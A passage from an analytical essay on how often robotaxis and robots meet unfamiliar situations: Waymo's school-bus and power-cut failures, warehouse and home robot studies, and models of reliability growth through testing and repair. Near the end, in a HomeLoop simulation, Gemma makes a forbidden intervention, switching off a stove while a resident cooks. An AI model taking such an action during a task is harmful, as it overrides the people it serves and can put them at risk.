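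All three schemes are defensible, but they give different answers about whether new types are becoming rarer. The counts are also tiny, with three types in the first period and four in the second. Assuming 140 million miles since, a 95% range for the change in rate runs from about a sixfold fall to a sixfold rise. There are too few types to estimate the tail exponent usefully.

Changes in reporting effort could also produce an apparent trend. Waymo recalled its software after a single car entered a flooded road, but its decision to issue a recall over school buses took ten weeks and followed 12 citations. If the company has become quicker to file, or regulators quicker to ask, recalls per mile will rise even if the cars behave no worse.

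The types of problem on the list also depend on where the cars drive. Freeway closures can cause trouble only for a fleet that uses freeways, so expanding the operational design domain adds new types. Now that Waymo has left the freeways, the list will probably gain no new freeway types for a while, because of a lack of exposure rather than a better system.

### School buses: a common situation and an incomplete repair

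Stopped school buses are common, and drivers in the United States generally have to wait until the bus's red lights stop flashing and its stop arm folds away. Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) how its cars came to break this rule. The software had a separate feature for keeping clear of priority vehicles, including buses. In August 2025, Waymo released a new method for predicting what other road users intended to do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the way.

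Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. By 17 November, every affected car had a fix that prioritized waiting over clearing the way. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, covering 3,067 vehicles.

The violations continued, and Austin's school district had documented 19 incidents by the time Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, wrote to ask whether Waymo would stop driving during school pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested. Slashdot's *Waymo is Having a Hard Time Stopping For School Buses*, summarising a report in The Verge, later put the Austin total at at least 24, including four or more after the update.

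One of the later incidents had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus picking up children. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by federal accident investigators at the NTSB, the car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The November fix had changed the software's priorities, so it could not have prevented the assistant's mistake.

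Atlanta's figures also raise doubt about Waymo's original explanation. Education Week (2026) reports nine violations there since May 2025, a period that begins three months before the software release Waymo blamed. If any of the nine happened before that release, the release cannot have been the only cause.

The Austin district also tried to help Waymo train its cars, but Wired reported in March 2026 that this had not worked. Koopman cites the episode as evidence that extra training does not always fix an edge case. He speculates that systems trained end to end, from sensor data to driving, are hard to correct once they have learned a wrong behaviour. The car's question in January suggests that its software could not reliably interpret a scene most drivers would recognise immediately, so the stopped bus was probably an edge case in Koopman's sense, even though stopped buses are common. The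 mistaken yielding in the autumn looks more like a software fault, because Waymo says the problem appeared only after it changed code that had previously handled buses correctly.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the repair was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified came after the fix. The repair may still have reduced the incident rate, because the period after it was much longer. About nine school weeks passed between mid-September and the fix, and about 36 between the fix and the new inquiry. If the incidents were spread over that whole time, most could have come after the fix even if the weekly rate had dropped by nearly three-quarters.

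The estimate changes if the violations stopped earlier. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), Waymo says it has received no citations since March. If the incidents also stopped then, those after the repair fell within about 14 school weeks. For them to be the majority, the weekly rate could have fallen by at most slightly more than a third. Both calculations assume that NHTSA's earlier incidents began in mid-September. The total number of incidents is not public, so outsiders cannot tell which estimate is closer to the truth or how much the repair helped, though it clearly did not eliminate the problem.

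### A power cut: one cause, many cars

A single power cut that switched off traffic signals in San Francisco in December 2025 led to 1,593 long stops by Waymo's cars, whereas the school-bus incidents happened one car at a time. Waymo explained in a blog post that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant. The power cut caused so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road and added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks when its fleet was smaller.

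The designers had anticipated a single car meeting a dark traffic signal, but the trouble came from many cars meeting dark signals at once. All 1,593 stops would appear under a familiar heading in a log organised by what each car sees, which would hide this new problem.

A hypothetical example shows why it matters whether requests for help are independent. Suppose each of 1,000 cars asks for help once every ten hours on average, and each answer takes a minute. If the requests are independent, fewer than two assistants are busy on average, and more than ten would be needed only about once or twice in a million moments. But if a power cut makes 200 cars ask at once, ten assistants need 20 minutes to answer them all. Koopman urges companies to plan for such surges, and for hurricanes and earthquakes that they have not yet faced.

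Correlated events also distort estimates of novelty. The invented log from earlier has 10,000 events, including 1,200 types that occur once, which gives an estimated unseen mass of 12%. Adding the 1,593 stops as separate events of one type lowers the estimate to 10.4%, so a day when the whole fleet ran into trouble would make new situations look less likely. Counting the power cut as one event leaves the estimate at 12%.

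The effect on the margin of error is even larger. The 1,593 stops came from one power cut, and a single event in a year is consistent with a true rate anywhere from one in 40 years to five or six a year. If the stops had been independent and had come from a year of driving, an analyst could have stated the yearly rate to within about 5%.

Adding cars to the same city does little to narrow that range, because a larger fleet produces more stops in each power cut but doesn't increase the number of power cuts. For causes that affect a whole city, days of service in each city are a better measure of exposure than miles. A fleet in ten cities adds 70 days of service a week, whether it drives two million miles or four million.

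Waymo's recalls contain smaller clusters. The filing on construction zones gives dates for 13 events, and 12 of them happened on two days, with five in Phoenix on 19 April and seven in the Bay Area on 18 May. The February 2024 recall followed two Waymo cars hitting the same towed pickup within minutes of each other. When every car runs the same software, the next car to encounter a situation is likely to make the same mistake as the first.

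### How many failures involved an unfamiliar situation?

Few of the failures since mid-2025 appear to involve situations nobody had anticipated. A software change caused the school-bus violations of autumn 2025, and a human mistake caused the one on 12 January. On the flooded road, the car detected the hazard but responded too weakly. Waymo said that cars in the Bay Area gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

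The problem with the Phoenix closures was partly missing information. The road authorities had planned the closures in advance, and Waymo's remedy included better ways of identifying them as well as new software. The child's case remains open, and the behaviour of other road users may turn out to matter.

That leaves the officer who disappeared from view and the moving police roadblock as the best candidates for unfamiliar situations. They are two of eight failures, counting the two kinds of school-bus violation and the two kinds of construction-zone entry separately. The descriptions are short, and another reader might sort them differently.

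Recalls also overrepresent common situations, because a company is more likely to recall its software over a defect it expects to cause trouble again. A bizarre event that seems unlikely to recur may never lead to a filing, so the true share of unfamiliar situations among all failures could be higher than two in eight. News coverage probably overrepresents unfamiliar situations.

Research on the AI Incident Database does not establish whether each system had met the situation before, which is rarely clear from a news story. Zheng and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Hong and co-authors that used text mining to find which variables contributed most to the incidents.

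A study that sorted incidents by cause would have to allow for explanations that change. In October 2025, the public evidence about Waymo vehicles and school buses was one strange manoeuvre in Atlanta, which could easily have been taken for an edge case. By December, Waymo had attributed the behaviour to a software release, and in January a remote assistant's error led to the same violation.

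## Evidence from robots in warehouses, homes and streets

Counting types of robotaxi failure requires deciding whether two closed-lane incidents are the same type. Warehouse robots that handle products largely avoid this problem because every product has a barcode. If each distinct product counts as a type, a log of scans can be used to calculate how often the robot meets a new one. Mobile and household robots have no such ready-made types, but a few studies of them report both the number of failures and the hours, distance or trials over which they occurred.

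### New objects in an Amazon warehouse

*ARMBench* (Mitash, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset of more than 235,000 picks by a robot arm in an Amazon warehouse. The arm uses suction to lift products one at a time out of a mixed container. The picks cover more than 190,000 distinct objects, so about four in five picks added an object new to the dataset.

These totals also limit how many objects can have appeared exactly once. The dataset includes 45,000 repeat picks. If each repeat involved a different object, 145,000 objects appeared once. If all the repeats involved a single object, nearly 190,000 did. Dividing these counts by the number of picks, as in the Good–Turing estimate, gives a 62% to 81% chance that the next pick would be of an object missing from the dataset.

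That range is valid only if the picks are a random sample of the robot's work, and Mitash and colleagues do not say how they selected the picks. If they favoured varied picks, the true chance is lower.

Even a random sample with these totals would not establish a heavy tail. A stock of about 530,000 equally common objects would produce the same totals, and new objects would nearly run out after several million picks. A power law with β just below 1 would also produce them, but new objects would keep appearing at almost the same rate. The number of repeats for each object would help distinguish these cases.

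The warehouse may have handled an object before even if it is missing from the dataset. Most of the objects seem to have had reference images from earlier handling there. Mitash and colleagues say that some had none, and treat those as typical of new arrivals, but they don't say how many. That number would have been the dataset's closest approximation to a real novelty rate.

Mitash and colleagues chose the dataset's 20% share of "novel" objects themselves. To test whether software can identify products, they hid the reference images for a fifth of the picked objects. The better of two methods identified 61.9% correctly before picking, compared with 77.2% when it had all the images. Four-fifths of 77.2% is 61.8%, so nearly the whole drop comes from objects that the software could not match because their reference images had been removed.

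Barcodes also divide objects more finely than a gripper needs. In one of the dataset's difficult cases, two products differ only in the flavour of coffee printed on the packet. A robot that can lift one can presumably lift the other, so an item with an unfamiliar barcode is often no harder for the robot to handle.

Familiar objects, however, can be difficult in an unfamiliar arrangement. Mitash and colleagues trained software to outline the objects in mixed containers and scored it on a scale from 0 to 1. It scored 0.72 on similar containers, 0.25 on containers in another warehouse, and 0.11 on containers tightly packed with copies of one product. Counting new barcodes would not reveal the problem with tightly packed copies.

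ARMBench gives no defect rate either, because its makers chose how many ordinary examples to include and one pick can supply several images. Defects make up about 4% of its videos, with 4,070 showing packaging that opened or came apart and 100,000 showing no defects. They make up about 16% of its images, with 19,303 showing defects, including cases where the robot picked up several objects at once, and 100,000 showing ordinary picks.

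### Failures that a robot can retry

*Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) is a better source for failure rates. It analyses the 100,000 most recent attempts by a different Amazon robot to push products into crowded fabric shelves in a working warehouse, where people checked every outcome.

| Outcome | Share of attempts | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Product stored correctly | 85.86% | None |
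| Product not stored, but still in the gripper | 9.31% | The robot can try again later |
| A product falls to the floor | 3.77% | A person has to deal with it |
| A product is damaged | 0.24% | A person has to deal with it |
| Other defects, such as a product sticking out | 0.82% | Someone should correct it |

About two-thirds of the failures therefore caused only a delay, typically of less than 20 seconds. If every retry had the same odds as a first attempt, the robot would eventually store 94.7% of the products and drop, damage or misplace the other 5.3%. Real retries could succeed less often, because a product the robot has already failed to store is more likely to be awkward, or more often, because the robot can choose a roomier shelf.

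A car that drives past a worker's stop sign can't try again. When failures do little harm, developers can also deliberately seek out situations where a robot might fail. While collecting training data, Hudson and colleagues had the robot make riskier or random choices up to 5% of the time, which would be hard to justify on a public road.

Inexpensive failures still matter when there are many of them. People at Amazon store products this way more than 14 billion times a year, and Hudson and colleagues designed the robot to handle 80% of items. At the measured damage rate, a fleet of these robots doing 80% of that work would damage about 27 million products a year.

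Most of the failures that Hudson and colleagues explain have ordinary causes. The robot swept aside products already on the shelf in a fifth of its attempts, and these attempts accounted for nearly half of the failures. A device that pulls back the shelf's elastic bands failed to clear them on 4.8% of attempts, and these failures caused 19% of the falls. Falls, bent books, crushed light boxes and contact with the robot's metal plank accounted for at least 55% of the damage. Hudson and colleagues break down the failures by movement and cause, so their breakdown doesn't show whether the robot failed more often with products that were new to it.

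Wang, van Baar and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success*, found a similar pattern in picking. Their dataset of roughly 430,000 labelled picks, from an open-ended range of products, has about 11 successes for every failure. The difficult products they describe are heavy, floppy, transparent, round or irregular. A million different products may therefore present a fairly short list of physical difficulties, although combinations, such as a transparent box with a heavy, loose load, make the list longer.

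### How a controlled workplace shortens the tail

Before a product reaches the shelving robot, a person inspects it and keeps back anything unsuitable, such as liquids. Unlike a driverless car, the robot therefore has a person to enforce the limits of its operational design domain. Amazon's picking robot has a similar safeguard at a later stage, when it prompts workers to take over items it cannot handle (*Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, 2026).

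A filter like this could remove nearly all of the remaining novelty while turning away very little of the work. In the heavy-tailed example from the start, which uses invented frequencies and β = 0.5, an inspector who admits only the 100 most common types would turn away about 0.6% of arrivals. After 100,000 encounters, the chance that the next one is of a new type would be about 0.22% without the inspector and roughly one in a million with the inspector.

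Amazon's inspectors select products by physical properties rather than rarity, so the real effect is probably smaller. One warehouse can hold more than a million distinct products, and new ones keep arriving. Inspection mainly reduces the range of physical problems the robots face, and people still have to handle the unusual products.

Rare problems are also easier to study in systems that operate at large scale. Li, Keipour and colleagues (2023) report in *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation* that Amazon's Robin robots handle up to 6 million packages a day. At that volume, a problem that affects one package in a million would occur about six times a day, often enough for engineers to study it within a week. By comparison, a robotaxi fleet that drives two million miles a week would meet a once-in-a-million-miles event twice a week on average.

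Factories are also controlled environments, but outsiders can't yet measure how much this helps humanoid robots. Figure AI says its humanoid robots worked ten-hour shifts at BMW and helped build more than 30,000 vehicles. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* notes that company reports on such work do not disclose how often people intervened.

### Mobile robots that ran for weeks

Indoor robots that share a building with the public have less protection. *The STRANDS Project* (Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues, 2016) describes robots that ran in an office in Britain and a care home in Vienna during 2014 and 2015. They covered 116 km in 43 runs. A run ended when a robot failed beyond recovery or needed expert help it had not requested.

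The average run lasted 28 hours in 2014 and nearly nine days in 2015, after the team had made the software more robust. There were only seven runs in 2015. Two ended because of bugs in the team's own software and four because of other software or hardware faults. The seventh ended when a decorator switched the robot off, and only that ending sounds like a situation nobody had planned for.

Problems that did not end a run were far more common. In 2015 the robots made 2,288 attempts to recover from navigation problems over 68 km, or one every 30 metres. Many were repeated attempts at the same problem. Counting only the 900 successful recoveries gives about one every 75 metres.

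Hawes and colleagues sorted all 2,288 attempts into three classes: a pressed bumper, no available path, and a robot stuck on carpet. These classes describe how the robot failed, not what it had met, so having only three of them is weak evidence that the tail of rare situations is very light. "No available path" covers 1,700 attempts and could include a crowd, a moved sofa or an open cupboard. The carpet, at least, was a familiar problem, but it remained unsolved, and only 16 of 263 attempts to get free of it worked.

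Intervention rates can depend heavily on whether they are measured against total deployment time or mission time. *AutoInspect* (2024), a more recent field study, reports 25 interventions on a walking robot that inspected an industrial site. Twelve were minor. The 13 more serious ones were 78 hours apart on average, which implies a deployment of about 42 days. The robot spent only 13 hours of that time on missions and walked 13.6 km during them, so the more serious interventions come to one per hour of mission time.

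The interventions also came in clusters, as disengagements did at Waymo and Pony AI. Several were caused by the same fault in the software that tracks the robot's position. The fault appeared only after the robot had run long enough for its computer to heat up and slow down. A short test would probably have missed it, because the new condition was in the robot itself rather than its surroundings and took time to develop. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) likewise recommends long deployments and explicit logs of small errors, such as failed docking and lost network connections.

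### Sidewalk robots and the missing intervention rate

Sidewalk delivery robots now have much more exposure than any of these research robots. Serve Robotics had about 2,050 of them in 44 American cities at the end of March 2026 (Kataria, 2026, *Serve Robotics' revenue forecast to surge nearly tenfold to $26 million*). The company reports more than 100,000 deliveries and a 99.8% completion rate, according to The Robot Report.

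If that rate applies to all the deliveries, about 200 per 100,000 failed. The rate does not measure how often the robots needed help, since a delivery with five calls to a remote supervisor still counts as complete. BTW Media points out that Serve's public record includes neither an intervention rate nor a denominator for incidents.

Sherwood News reports another company estimate, that the robots can navigate more than 80% of their environment autonomously. A percentage like this can't be converted into a count of interventions. Over one kilometre, 80% autonomy could mean one 200-metre stretch under human control or 40 stretches of five metres. Interventions can be that short. *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (2025) reports that walking robots covered more than 80% of their distance autonomously and that most interventions covered less than five metres.

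*Learning Sidewalk Autopilot from Multi-Scale Imitation with Corrective Behavior Expansion* (2026) reports a small experiment in which a new navigation system needed four interventions on a 400-metre route, while two versions of an older system needed 11 and 19. With only four events, the true average for the new system could be anywhere from about one to ten per 400 metres. The researchers also had a pedestrian cross the robot's path twice on each route, so even a precise rate would partly reflect these staged crossings.

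### Homes that the robot has never seen

In September 2026, Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model on humanoid robots in 30 rented homes that the robots had never entered. The robots completed 56% of trials at tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, according to *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026). *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (爱范儿, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives the count as 237 successes in 420 trials. If the trials were independent, sampling error alone would put the true rate between about 52% and 61%. The real margin is probably wider, because trials in the same home, 14 on average, may not be independent.

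腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, another Chinese report, explains that Figure chose homes and objects missing from its task-specific training data. Every trial therefore included this kind of novelty by design, so the other 44% does not measure how often unanticipated situations occur. The three tasks were familiar, because Figure had trained the robots on them elsewhere.

The scoring was also strict, with no partial credit, and a trial failed if a person had to step in for safety. Tidying the living room meant putting away all 13 to 15 toys. A robot that handled each toy correctly 96% of the time, with independent errors, would put away all 14 toys in only 56% of trials.

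A comparison model with the same task training, but without Figure's large dataset of human behaviour, succeeded in 9% of trials. The homes were equally new to both models, so the difference in success rates reflects how often each model failed in unfamiliar situations rather than how often it met them.

None of this shows how much the unfamiliar homes lowered the robots' success rate. Figure's previous model had about the same success rate at a single site where it had local training data, but the two models differ in other ways. The table lists tests that each compare one model in familiar and unfamiliar settings, including one test in simulation.

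| | Kind of test | Familiar setting | Unfamiliar setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | Laboratory, four tasks | about 72% | about 13% lower, with unseen objects |
| ACT | Laboratory, four tasks | 48% | 5%, with unseen objects |
| Gemma | Simulation, 174 pairs of home and task | 60.3% | 42.0%, in ten other homes |

*Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) reports laboratory results for π0, a general-purpose robot model already trained on many robots and tasks, and ACT, a simpler method that learns from demonstrations. The same unfamiliar objects reduced one system's success modestly and eliminated nearly all of the other's, so no single adjustment for unfamiliarity applies to every robot.

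π0's successor did well in a similar comparison. *π0.5* (2025) describes a version trained in 104 locations that performed about as well in mock homes as a control trained on data from those same homes. The researchers also tried the full model in three real homes, with ten trials for each task and room, but scored it by the share of steps completed. Those scores are not comparable with Figure's.

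Results published by Physical Intelligence, the company behind both π models, suggest why unfamiliar objects caused so little trouble. π0.5 went for the object named in its instructions 86% of the time when that kind of object was in its robot training data and 94% of the time when it was not. When the model was trained without images and text from the web, its rate for unfamiliar kinds fell to 80%, while its rate for familiar kinds stayed at 86%. Many of the "unseen" objects were probably new only to the robot data, because the web data already included pictures of them.

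*HomeLoop* (2026) is a simulation in which language models direct a household robot and smart devices. Google's Gemma attempted 174 pairs, each combining a task with one of ten homes other than the main house. If Gemma had done as well in each home as it did at the same task in the main house, it would have passed 105 pairs (60.3%). It passed 73, failing 40 of the expected 105 and passing eight others. A simple scripted program had completed all 174, so impossible layouts do not explain the failures. The 60.3% is less reliable than it looks, however, because it comes from just 11 tasks that Gemma had passed in the main house.

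### Why homes differ from roads

Streets in different towns are fairly similar because they share lane markings, signs and traffic rules, but no comparable standards determine where a family keeps its towels or how its drawers open. *Transferability Through Cooperative Competitions* (2026) describes a European competition in which teams struggled with cabinets and dishwashers in kitchens they had chosen, and struggled more in kitchens assigned at random.

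Homes have fewer fast-moving strangers than streets do, and a household robot that is unsure can usually stop without being hit from behind. Many surprises that would be dangerous on a road are therefore only a nuisance indoors. Some are still dangerous, including some that don't involve movement. In the HomeLoop simulation, Gemma made no forbidden intervention in the main house, but it switched off the stove while a resident was cooking in seven of the eight other homes where the researchers ran that task.

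The variety is also mostly between homes. A robot that stays with one family works in the same rooms every day, so new situations may be frequent in the first week and much rarer a month later. As in the earlier invented example of 100 pooled sites, a maker would need a separate discovery curve for each home, starting on the day the robot arrives. Figure's test and π0.5's trials don't provide such curves because they measure how well a robot does in a home that is still new to it.

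## What finding and fixing faults achieves under different tails

When a car or robot fails in a situation its developers had not prepared for, they can change the software to handle that situation. The blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* calls this loop "drive/fail/fix" and warns that a heavy tail could keep it from ever reaching acceptable safety. Whether that happens depends on how many other situations would still make the system fail and how rare each one is.

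### A model of driving, failing and fixing

Suppose a system has N fault types, meaning situation types in which it fails. Type i causes λi failures per mile on average, and developers repair it permanently the first time they see it. If failures are independent, the chance that type i has caused none in t miles is e^(−λi t). For example, a type that causes a failure every 10 million miles has a 37% chance of staying hidden for 10 million miles, but only a 0.7% chance of staying hidden for 50 million. A hidden type adds λi to the failure rate and a repaired type adds nothing, so the expected residual failure rate after t miles is

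Σ λi e^(−λi t)

This has the same form as the unseen mass but covers only types that cause failures, so the relevant β is the one for fault rates. That β could be lower than the β for situations if the system handles most rare situations correctly.

Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction*, found an upper limit on the residual rate that can be calculated without knowing any of the λi. Testing removes common types early, and extremely rare ones add little, so types with intermediate rates contribute most. The contribution λe^(−λt) is largest when its slope with respect to λ, (1 − λt)e^(−λt), is zero, which happens at λ = 1/t. A type with that rate contributes 1/(et), where e is about 2.718, so the total for N types is at most N/(et). With 100 types and a billion miles of testing, the limit is about one failure per 27 million miles.

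Bishop and Bloomfield (2003), in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, list three assumptions behind the bound: that removing one fault leaves the failure rates of the others unchanged, that those rates stay constant over time, and that developers detect and correct every fault as soon as it causes a failure. All three are doubtful for cars, but keeping them for now makes the model easier to follow.

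### Koopman's safety ceiling

Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, used two hypothetical cases to show why the number of types of surprise matters. In both, a car meets one unsafe surprise per million miles at the start of testing. The surprises come from 100 equally rare types in one case and from 100,000 in the other. The table applies the formula above to both.

| | 100 types | 100,000 types |
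|---|---|---|
| Miles per failure from any one type | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Miles per failure from all types, at the start | 1 million | 1 million |
| Types found in a billion miles | almost certainly all | about 1,000 |
| Miles per failure after a billion miles | 22 billion | 1.01 million |

A billion miles is about 25 round trips on every road in the world, according to Koopman. With 100,000 types, that driving and about 1,000 perfect repairs improve the car by 1%. The 22 billion miles in the other case is an average over a 99.5% chance that no faults remain and a small chance that one remains and causes a failure every 100 million miles.

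The developer can't use the initial failure rate to tell the two cases apart, but the difference shows up well before a billion miles. After 100 million miles, the car with 100 types would have failed about 63 times and would be down to one failure per 2.7 million miles. The other car would have failed about 100 times, almost always in a different way, and would still be failing as often as it did at the start.

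Neither case has a heavy tail in the sense that matters for testing, because all the types are equally common. With enough testing, the car with 100,000 types would improve very quickly, from one failure per 2.7 million miles after 100 billion miles of testing to one per 22 billion miles after a trillion. Koopman's "ceiling" is therefore a limit on what a developer can achieve with affordable testing, since under the model's assumptions a finite list of faults eventually runs out.

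The N/(et) bound is too loose to be useful in the second case. After a billion miles it allows one failure every 27,000 miles, which is far worse than the car's failure rate on the first day, and it only drops below that starting rate after 37 billion miles. If the list of fault types is effectively endless, the bound is infinite at any mileage. The number of fault types with rates near 1/t is more useful, because these faults are rare enough to have escaped testing so far and common enough to matter.

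### When ten times the testing gives ten times the reliability

Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999), in *Murphy’s law, the fitness of evolving species*, studied what happens when fault rates spread evenly over a very wide range. In their model, the density of faults with rate λ is k/λ for some constant k. There are then as many faults that occur once in 1 to 10 million miles as there are that occur once in 10 to 100 million. The residual failure rate is

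∫ λ × (k/λ) × e^(−λt) dλ = k/t

The average distance between failures is therefore t/k, so making the system ten times as reliable takes ten times as much testing. The probability that any given fault remains undetected still falls exponentially as testing continues, but overall progress is slow because there are rarer faults left to find at every stage.

The light-tailed example from the start, where each fault type is half as common as the one before, behaves this way, with k about 1.44. After a billion miles, a car with such faults would fail about once per 690 million miles, even though it has infinitely many fault types.

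Brady and colleagues present k/t as a general result for large systems, but their derivation assumes that the failure rate multiplied by t stays nearly constant over a wide range of testing. This assumption fails for Koopman's 100,000 types, where the product is about 990 after a billion miles, rises to 36,800 after 100 billion and falls to 45 after a trillion. The k/t rule needs a wide and even spread of fault rates, and only measurement can show whether a system has one.

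With a heavy tail, the residual rate falls more slowly than 1/t. The density of faults is then proportional to λ^(−1−β), and the same integral shows that the residual rate falls as t^(β−1), as the unseen mass does. At β = 0.5, ten times the testing makes the system only about three times as reliable.

### What old software records show

The best-known measurements of fault rates come from Edward Adams, who analysed design errors that IBM customers reported between 1975 and 1980. Brady and colleagues cite his data in support of their model, but argue that he misread his own tables, which list the density multiplied by λ rather than the density itself. On their reading, the density falls as λ^(−1.5) among the more frequent faults and as λ^(−1) among the rarer ones, which corresponds to β = 0.5 early in testing and β close to 0 later.

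A lognormal distribution would produce a similar bend. According to Bishop and Bloomfield, Mullen found that a lognormal fits Adams's data better than Adams's power law. The lognormal's spread, σ, was between 2.6 and 3.5 for five IBM products. With σ = 3, the density falls as λ^(−1.5) at about 90 times the median rate and as λ^(−1) at the median. Below the median it falls more slowly, so a developer who tests long enough would eventually do better than k/t.

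Bishop and Bloomfield also suggest why fault rates might be lognormal. A fault deep inside a program causes a failure only if execution takes a particular turn at each of many branches, so the failure rate is a product of many probabilities. The logarithm of such a product tends towards a bell curve. They checked this on a program of about 10,000 lines written for the European Space Agency and found that the execution rates of its parts were roughly lognormal. Traffic situations that need several conditions at once might follow a similar pattern, but those conditions are often related, and the argument gives no value of σ for driving.

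Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, report that about a third of the faults in Adams's data caused errors only once in every 5,000 years of execution. Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, describes the same third as a share of customers' reports, and concludes that testing can find only the faults behind two-thirds of failures. If the third is a share of distinct faults, as Littlewood and Strigini say, that conclusion is too pessimistic, because the rarest third of faults would cause far less than a third of failures. Repairing any one of them would make almost no difference to a typical user.

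These records are decades old and come from operating systems and similar products. They remain important because they include exposure, meaning how long the software had run. Jones (2020) explains in *What do we know about software reliability?* that IBM knew this because it charged customers by machine usage, and that most collections of fault reports lack this figure. He also calls the dataset tiny.

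Two smaller studies point to different tails. *Software reliability* describes an experiment in which researchers ran a program repeatedly on independently generated inputs. As they corrected errors, the logarithm of the failure rate fell almost in a straight line, so each correction reduced the failure rate by about the same proportion. This is the pattern expected with a light tail, and it leads to k/t.

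The command and control system in Littlewood and Strigini's own example improved more slowly. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew 11.7-fold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew only 3.7-fold. If a power law describes that period, β is about 0.47, and a tenfold improvement would take about 80 times as much testing. The estimated times came from a model fitted to the failures, and faulty repairs may also have slowed progress. Still, a β near 0.5 seems realistic for at least some complex software.

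### Repairs that fail

Brady and colleagues mention a version of the model, which they credit to Adams, with a correction factor of 0.85. This can be read as an 85% chance that each attempt to repair a fault succeeds. If attempts are independent, a type survives t miles with probability e^(−0.85λt). The residual rate is then what perfect repair would have achieved after 0.85t miles, so for any shape of tail, the developer needs only about 18% more driving to reach the same result.

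The result is much worse if some types can never be repaired. If 15 of Koopman's 100 types were like this, then after a billion miles the car would still fail once every 6.7 million miles instead of once every 22 billion, and further testing would not help. Waymo's cars continued to have trouble with school buses after its November 2025 fix, which shows why it matters whether a repair needs a second attempt or the system cannot learn the right behaviour.

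A repair can also create a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the damage from a bad fix has no upper limit and that most models don't include it. This risk matters more as a system improves, because each successful repair removes less. In Koopman's case with 100,000 types, the 1,000 or so repairs from a billion miles of testing together remove one failure per 100 million miles. A single bad repair that causes a failure every 100 million miles would cancel all of them. When the remaining faults are this rare, leaving some of them alone may be safer unless the developer can test each change very thoroughly.

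### Repairs that fix many types at once

In the model so far, each repair removes one fault type. Suppose instead that fault types come in groups of g equally rare types, and that repairing one type repairs its whole group. The first failure anywhere in a group triggers the repair, so each type survives with probability e^(−gλt), just as if the test mileage were multiplied by g.

If each repair fixes a group of 1,000 types, Koopman's 100,000 types become 100 groups, each of which causes a failure every 100 million miles. This is the same as his other case, so a billion miles of testing would leave one failure per 22 billion miles instead of one per 1.01 million. The two cases can therefore describe the same car on the same roads, differing only in how much each repair fixes. For this purpose, a "type" should include everything that one repair fixes.

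People who expect learned systems to overcome the tail are in effect arguing that g is large. Training changes a system's response to many inputs at once, including inputs that nobody collected. A car that learns to tell whether a pole is fixed in the ground could handle thousands of scenes with road workers, even if each looked different in a log. Broad training may also prevent failures before anyone sees them, as web data seems to have done for the robot model π0.5 with unfamiliar objects.

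Koopman argues that there are, for practical purposes, infinitely many edge cases, partly because the right response depends on local customs and events. His examples from Pittsburgh include parking chairs, which residents use to reserve spaces, and students running across a busy road just before classes start. Learning about one probably doesn't help much with the other.

Broad repairs don't necessarily make a heavy tail light. If every repair covers 100 types, the failure rate is 10% of what it would be with narrow repairs when β = 0.5, and 40% when β = 0.8. In both cases, each further tenfold improvement requires multiplying the amount of data by the same factor as with narrow repairs. To change β, repairs would have to cover more types as the types become rarer. That could happen if most rare situations were unusual combinations of a few basic difficulties, as with the products that warehouse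 robots struggle to pick up.

A developer could use its own logs to test whether later software versions are less likely to fail in new situations. For each version, it would freeze the software, record every situation type the fleet then met for the first time, and count how many caused a failure. The situations must date from after the freeze, because otherwise some might have been in the training data.

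A narrower test would measure how well a single repair generalizes. After finding a fault, developers would collect several related types of situation, retrain the system on only some of them, and compare failure rates on the others before and after retraining. If the failure rate fell as much on the types left out of retraining as on those included, g would be large. Developers would also have to recheck unrelated situations, since a repair that helps in one group may make performance worse in another.

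A falling number of failures per mile is weaker evidence, because narrow repairs of common faults would produce it too.

### A world that keeps producing new types

The model also assumed a fixed list of fault types, but new vehicles, signs and habits will keep appearing on roads, as electric scooters did. Koopman (2025) adds in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that every software update or change in the operating environment may invalidate earlier experience.

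Brady and colleagues modelled the effect of new faults in living organisms, where mutations keep adding defects while natural selection removes them. The failure rate becomes k/t plus a constant equal to the rate at which new defects arise. They left the constant out of their software model because automated tests can quickly catch new bugs in parts of a program that have already passed. Those tests do not help when a new kind of vehicle appears on the street, so a model of driving that includes a minimum failure rate seems appropriate.

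The floor exists because new fault types keep appearing. If developers repair each type after its first failure, every type causes one failure, and failures eventually occur as often as new types appear. Suppose 50 new types appear each year and a fleet drives two million miles a week. The fleet would eventually have about 50 failures a year, or one per 2.1 million miles. A fleet ten times as large would still have about 50 failures a year, or one per 21 million miles.

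This advantage of size mostly disappears if repairs take time. Suppose each new type causes a failure every 10 million miles until developers repair it, and each repair takes ten weeks.

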